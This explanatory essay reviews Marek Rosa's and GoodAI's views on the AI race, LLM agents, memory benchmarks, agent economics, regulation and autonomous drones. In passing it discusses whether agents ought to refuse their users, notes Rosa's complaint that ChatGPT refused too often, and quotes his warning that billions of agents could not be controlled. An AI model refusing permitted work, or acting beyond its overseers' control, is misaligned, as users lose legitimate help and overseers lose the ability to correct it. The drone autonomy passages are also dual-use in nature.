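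On 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic and the other companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would if they were competing, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions.

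The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But competition makes it hard to slow down alone. In the two-team example, if only one team returns to complete safety, the other can win by taking a risk. If the plaintiffs win, companies could therefore still slow down individually, but they could not make the agreement that might make slowing down easier.

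Rosa and his co-authors had treated trust as a condition for cooperation. In this case, however, the companies' leaders agreed publicly within a day, and the obstacle was competition law. Amodei had expected that obstacle and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for a waiver. Sharing safety research, as the Prague group proposed, would probably be easier to defend in court than a joint limit on the speed of development.

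On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A commenter wondered whether it was just a normal gap between training runs. If the delay was a real sacrifice, it shows that competition does not always prevent a developer from choosing safety. It is still compatible with the Armstrong model, in which a leading team can give up some of its lead to take precautions.

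Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages others to race too. The same objection applies to Rosa's advice about the good guys.

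Rosa's question about people who refuse to cooperate is also still open. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he thought the US should resume work, but as slowly as it could without losing.

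## What changed in his views after large language models arrived?

Rosa stopped trying to grow general AI from simple beginnings and started building on language models that other companies had trained. His goal stayed the same, but he now thought it was much closer. In GoodAI's *It writes essays, makes up jokes, draws* (2023), a translated Forbes interview, he said that ChatGPT might be a few steps from general AI, but that it lacked sight, the ability to use tools, long-term memory and a goal to pursue. In GoodAI's *The Tipping Point* (2023), an interview with a Slovak newspaper, he added that it would have to run in a cycle, working on a request without waiting for a person's next message. He thought a system that had all of this and could learn from experience would be a general, human-level AI.

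It isn't entirely clear when he changed course. In July 2023 he dated GoodAI's work on LLM agents to 2021. But in *Marek Rosa*, the November 2022 interview, he said his team had "recently" switched its AI game to pre-trained language models; the original idea was that players would train the characters themselves. He spent much more of the interview on Badger. The two accounts can both be true if the game team began experimenting while the main research programme carried on.

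### How the agents work

The game became AI People, in which language models control the characters. In the April 2023 Forbes interview that GoodAI translated, Rosa described a scene in which a player tells a married character that her husband has kissed another woman. The design that Rosa published that July would handle it roughly like this:

1. A designer has described the wife's personality in ordinary prose. The software sends the language model this description, what she has just heard and any memories that seem relevant.
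2. The model writes what such a person would do. Suppose she decides to confront her husband.
3. The game has no single action for that, so the model splits the goal into smaller tasks, such as finding him and speaking to him, until the game can carry out each one.
4. If a task succeeds, the agent moves on. If it fails, perhaps because the husband has left the house, the model revises the plan.
5. The software saves the conversation, her thoughts, the plan and the result in long-term memory.

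In Rosa's example, the wife beat her husband with a frying pan, although nobody had scripted it. Rosa said that in another run the husband might convince her that the player was lying, and she would attack the player instead.

The long-term memory is a vector database. It stores each memory with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the software can find a related memory even if the wording is different. GoodAI's software also factors in how recent and important a memory is.

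### Memory without a school

Rosa still wanted AI to keep learning after deployment, but he dropped the School for AI. A language model already has much of what the school was supposed to teach. GoodAI released a test of long-term memory in February 2024. In *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark*, Rosa (2024) presented the 2017 Gradual Learning contest as an earlier attempt to encourage ideas on the same problem.

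Rosa's agents had not solved continual learning. In April 2023 he told Forbes that they couldn't "even learn from their mistakes and experiences". Three months later, in a post inviting people to join the company, he wrote that the agents learned from feedback. By March 2024 he was again listing a lack of continual learning among the faults of LLM agents. The first and last statements are more credible than the second because he had nothing to gain from them.

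*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), which Rosa co-wrote, reports the fullest results from the memory test. The researchers held one long conversation with each system and mixed 11 kinds of task into it. For example, they changed a shopping list several times and then asked what was on it, or asked for the joke they had told a certain number of hours earlier. They varied how far back the necessary information lay, from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

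Mixing the tasks was enough to lower a model's score. Llama 3 70B, an open model, scored 8.2 out of 11 when the tasks came separately but 1.9 out of 10 when the researchers mixed them, even though each task went back only 2,000 tokens. With GoodAI's memory system, it scored 6.9 on the mixed tasks.

These are some of the scores out of 11 for longer spans. "Context" is the amount of text a system could read at once.

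| System | Context | 32,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with memory | 16,384 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with memory | 16,384 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Separate memory systems helped when the conversation was longer than the model's context. In shorter conversations the ordinary models did as well or better, and Gemini, which could read everything at once, beat every memory system at the longest spans. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues repeated each task only three times per run, so the smaller differences mean little. Cost was the better argument for separate memory. In the February results, agents with a context of 8,000 tokens did 13% better than GPT-4 turbo for less than 16%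 of the price.

The benchmark also mostly tests memory rather than gradual learning, in which earlier tasks speed up later ones. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues did not test whether learning one thing helps or harms learning another, and left that for future work.

### An agent for everyone

In March 2024, Rosa predicted in *Solo creators enhanced by a legion of AI agents* that within five years every individual would be able to employ AI agents from the cloud. For example, someone who couldn't program or draw would describe a computer game to an agent, which would ask questions, hire other agents if there was a lot of work, and deliver the game in seconds or minutes. Rosa expected agents to replace "most or all human workers" and thought this would free people from having to work for one another.

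He supported the forecast by comparing an agent's cost with a worker's wage. The average Czech hourly wage was 350 CZK, while an agent that produced a million tokens of thought in an hour would cost 44 CZK (about $2), or about an eighth as much. But employers pay for finished work, and Rosa wrote in the same essay that agents made frequent errors.

Suppose a job takes a person one hour, an agent uses a million tokens on each attempt, and someone on the average wage spends 15 minutes checking each result. Each attempt then costs about 132 CZK, most of it for checking. If half the attempts succeed, a finished job costs about 263 CZK and the agent is still cheaper than the person. If only a third succeed, it costs about 395 CZK and the person is cheaper. So Rosa's conclusion depends much more on the agent's reliability than on the price of tokens. He also left out some costs of employing a person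 beyond the wage, such as employers' contributions and office space.

Rosa predicted that people would be able to employ agents within five years, by March 2029. He gave no date for agents replacing workers, saying only that it would happen "in the near future". Cloud agents already exist in 2026, so the dated prediction looks fairly safe, although its word "every" may prove too strong.

Agents have not replaced most workers, and opinions differ on whether they will. Pěchouček, the rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague, is convinced that AI won't push people out of work completely, though he expects far higher demand for psychologists than for software engineers (CTU, 2026). The Czech fiscal council (Rozpočtová rada) makes a historical argument in *Umělá inteligence nám práci nevezme. Změní ji* ("AI won't take our work. It will change it"): machines once replaced most farm labour,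 and people moved into other jobs. That precedent is weakened by the fact that tractors couldn't do office work, whereas Rosa's agents would be able to do the new jobs too.

Some evidence from the AI companies supports his view. More than 1,000 of their employees have warned about the rapid automation of AI research, according to dev.ua's *Over 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Meta petition the US*. If agents can take over much of that research, they could probably take over a lot of other office work too. But evidence about what agents can do doesn't show how many people will lose their jobs.

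Rosa's deadlines have been optimistic. In April 2023 he said AI People would "certainly" come out that year, but GoodAI did not release an early version until September 2024. He also said GoodAI could still achieve its ten-year plan for general AI, which was due in 2024.

### Who controls the agents

In 2017 Rosa expected general AI to have its creator's values. By 2024 he barely mentioned the creator and likened the agent to a brush in a painter's hand. He wrote that an agent would align with its user's will and maximise the user's freedom "because it has no other master", and by alignment he meant obedience to one person.

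Spreading power among many people in this way partly answers his old fear that the winner of an AI race would do whatever it wanted. But it does not protect third parties. An agent that perfectly serves a dishonest landlord will help him cheat his tenants. The tenants could use agents of their own, but the landlord may be able to afford more of them. To protect other people, an agent must sometimes refuse its user, and then it no longer serves only its user but also follows the law or the company that trained it. Rosa did not discuss this conflict. In the January 2023 Forbes interview, he had accepted that ChatGPT's refusals protected against abuse, but thought it refused too often.

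In April 2023 he also raised a valid concern about the number of agents, telling Forbes that GoodAI could watch its agent in real time, but that with billions of such agents "no one would have a chance to control them". Eleven months later he was promising everyone an army of agents. He may have assumed that each owner would supervise their own, but people who use agents to save time probably won't watch them closely.

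A reader commented under the essay that whoever controls computation will control everything else, and named chip companies such as Nvidia. Rosa replied, "Yeah, I think this is true," and added that he hoped there would be several ways to provide computation. This is a serious concession, because if an agent runs in the cloud, the owner of the computers can raise the price or switch it off. Rosa promised end-to-end encryption, but that normally protects data only on its way to the server, where the model has to read it.

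He asked "from where will individuals derive their livelihoods?" if agents replace employment, but called this a discussion for another day. The question matters to the rest of his forecast because someone with no income could not afford even an agent at $2 an hour. His expectations had also become more drastic. In January 2023 he thought people whose work was automated would adapt and find new jobs, but that April he warned of "brutal effects on society".

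### Pauses and regulation

In the same April interview, Rosa called appeals to slow AI development "downright foolish". He was responding to an open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a six-month halt. He said the delay would solve nothing, theoretical articles would not help, and developers needed to keep training systems and test them carefully. He did want sensible regulation. He compared it with medicine, saying he would not take an untested drug but thought strict rules slowed innovation. The interview was translated into English, but Rosa also posted it on his blog, so he presumably accepted the wording.

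He had gone further a few months earlier. Commenting on the European Union's planned AI Act in GoodAI's *What if Europe is too hard on AI?* (2023), he argued that the healthiest approach was to regulate after a problem had occurred, because "not innovating may cost us more lives". This was a real change from 2017, when he told Red Herring that policy was needed before a tipping point, though he was already wary of strict rules then. Waiting for a problem is a poor rule for general AI if, as Rosa believed, such a system might redesign itself, though it is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, which the developer can correct.

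Rosa does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 proposals to slow AI down, or to have returned to the topic of the AI race in recent years. His blog is now largely a weekly games diary. In *Marek's Dev Diary* for 3 September, Rosa (2026) described how computer-controlled enemies in Space Engineers 2 warn their allies and retreat when they are hurt. In the entry for 3 December, he announced that the enemies would also get jetpacks and grenades. He is busy releasing a game and may have other things to write about, so his silence is not evidence that he has changed his mind.

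### From the weapons letter to drone swarms

In August 2017 Rosa signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) as founder and chief executive of GoodAI. The signatories, who included Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, asked governments to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to protect civilians. The word "ban" does not appear in the letter, but Morris (2017) noted in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* that the press release used it. GoodAI (2017) also announced its support for a ban.

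Two weeks later, in *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons*, Rosa (2017) wrote that he opposed only armed robots that decide for themselves whom to kill, not every military use of robots. He feared cheap, intelligent drones that somebody could fit with explosives, produce in millions and send out to find targets. A drone might cost $100, he wrote, while the United States had spent an average of $2.1 million on each soldier deployed in Afghanistan. One drone can't do everything a soldier does, but at those prices an army could buy 21,000 drones for the cost of one soldier, so his warning holds even if the comparison is very rough.

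GoodAI itself began working with drones a few years later. *Collective intelligence in practice* (Rosa, 2023) describes a pilot project that started in February 2023 with a crime-prevention charity in Hout Bay, South Africa. The Groundstation software let one person direct several drones without piloting them. By October, the drones could patrol, as well as detect and follow people and vehicles. For safety, a human always had to confirm a drone's next action, according to *Embodied collectives* (Rosa, 2023).

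In November 2025, *Prometheus* (Rosa, 2025) announced a more ambitious system that four engineers had built in four months. A person gives a drone a goal in words, such as searching the second floor for people. The drone sends a language model a text description of what its camera sees, and the model replies with commands to take off, turn or move to a given point. Separate software on the drone carries out these commands, builds a map and avoids obstacles. The model ran in the cloud, but Rosa wanted to put it on the drone so the drone could work without GPS or a radio signal. He listed rescue, industrial inspection, and "defense and logistics" as uses, and set up GoodAI Swarm Robotics to sell the system.

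The swarm is still mostly a plan. GoodAI's *Prometheus*, an unsigned product page from 2026, advertises drones with a model on board, but its development plan leaves onboard models to the last of three phases. In the current phase, a cloud model controls one real drone and coordinates several in simulation. GoodAI finished a second prototype in June 2026.

The main reason to think Rosa has been consistent is that neither he nor GoodAI describes the drones as armed. He never objected to military robots as such, and a drone that maps a burning building may save a firefighter's life. GoodAI also promises to start with civilian work and to keep a human "in command", setting the goals and limits.

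However, his 2017 warning was about what other people might do with cheap drones. Prometheus is meant to be cheap, work in swarms and search buildings by itself, so a buyer who wanted the weapon he described would mainly have to add explosives and change the instructions. He had told Red Herring that somebody could reprogram a driverless car as a weapon, and the same is true of drones. GoodAI calls Prometheus "dual-use by design" and is looking for investors who specialise in defence. It also plans to license the software to other manufacturers, which would leave GoodAI with less control over how it is used.

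Jan Faigl, who works on robotics at the Czech Technical University, told CTU (2026) that the vast majority of robots in the war in Ukraine are of civilian origin. Small drones there hunt individual soldiers, but a person still flies each one (CTU, 2026). GoodAI wants to remove the pilot because pilots are scarce and slow down complex missions. In a war, the pilot shortage also limits how many drones an army can use, and the pilot is the person who can decide not to attack.

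Human command is a weaker safeguard than the confirmation that Groundstation required. An armed drone without a signal could not receive permission to fire, so it would have to either hold its fire or choose the target itself. Rosa recognized this problem in 2017, when he pointed out that South Korea's sentry guns needed an official's permission to shoot and warned that dropping this requirement was only a matter of precedent.

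His reasoning about competition has changed more than his position on weapons. In 2017 he accepted that some countries would ignore a ban but denied that others had to copy them, comparing this to how the police fight the mafia without using torture. GoodAI (2026), again in an unsigned post, argued that "this technology will exist, and the question is who builds it and where", and that it should be built in Europe. This is the kind of reasoning that drives a race, and a company in any other country could make the same argument for building it there.

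The argument is easier to defend for unarmed rescue drones than for weapons, so there is no outright contradiction yet. GoodAI says it is open to defence work that fits European security and democratic values, but that could include armed drones. If its contracts and software licences banned autonomous killing, that would be much closer to what Rosa asked for in 2017.
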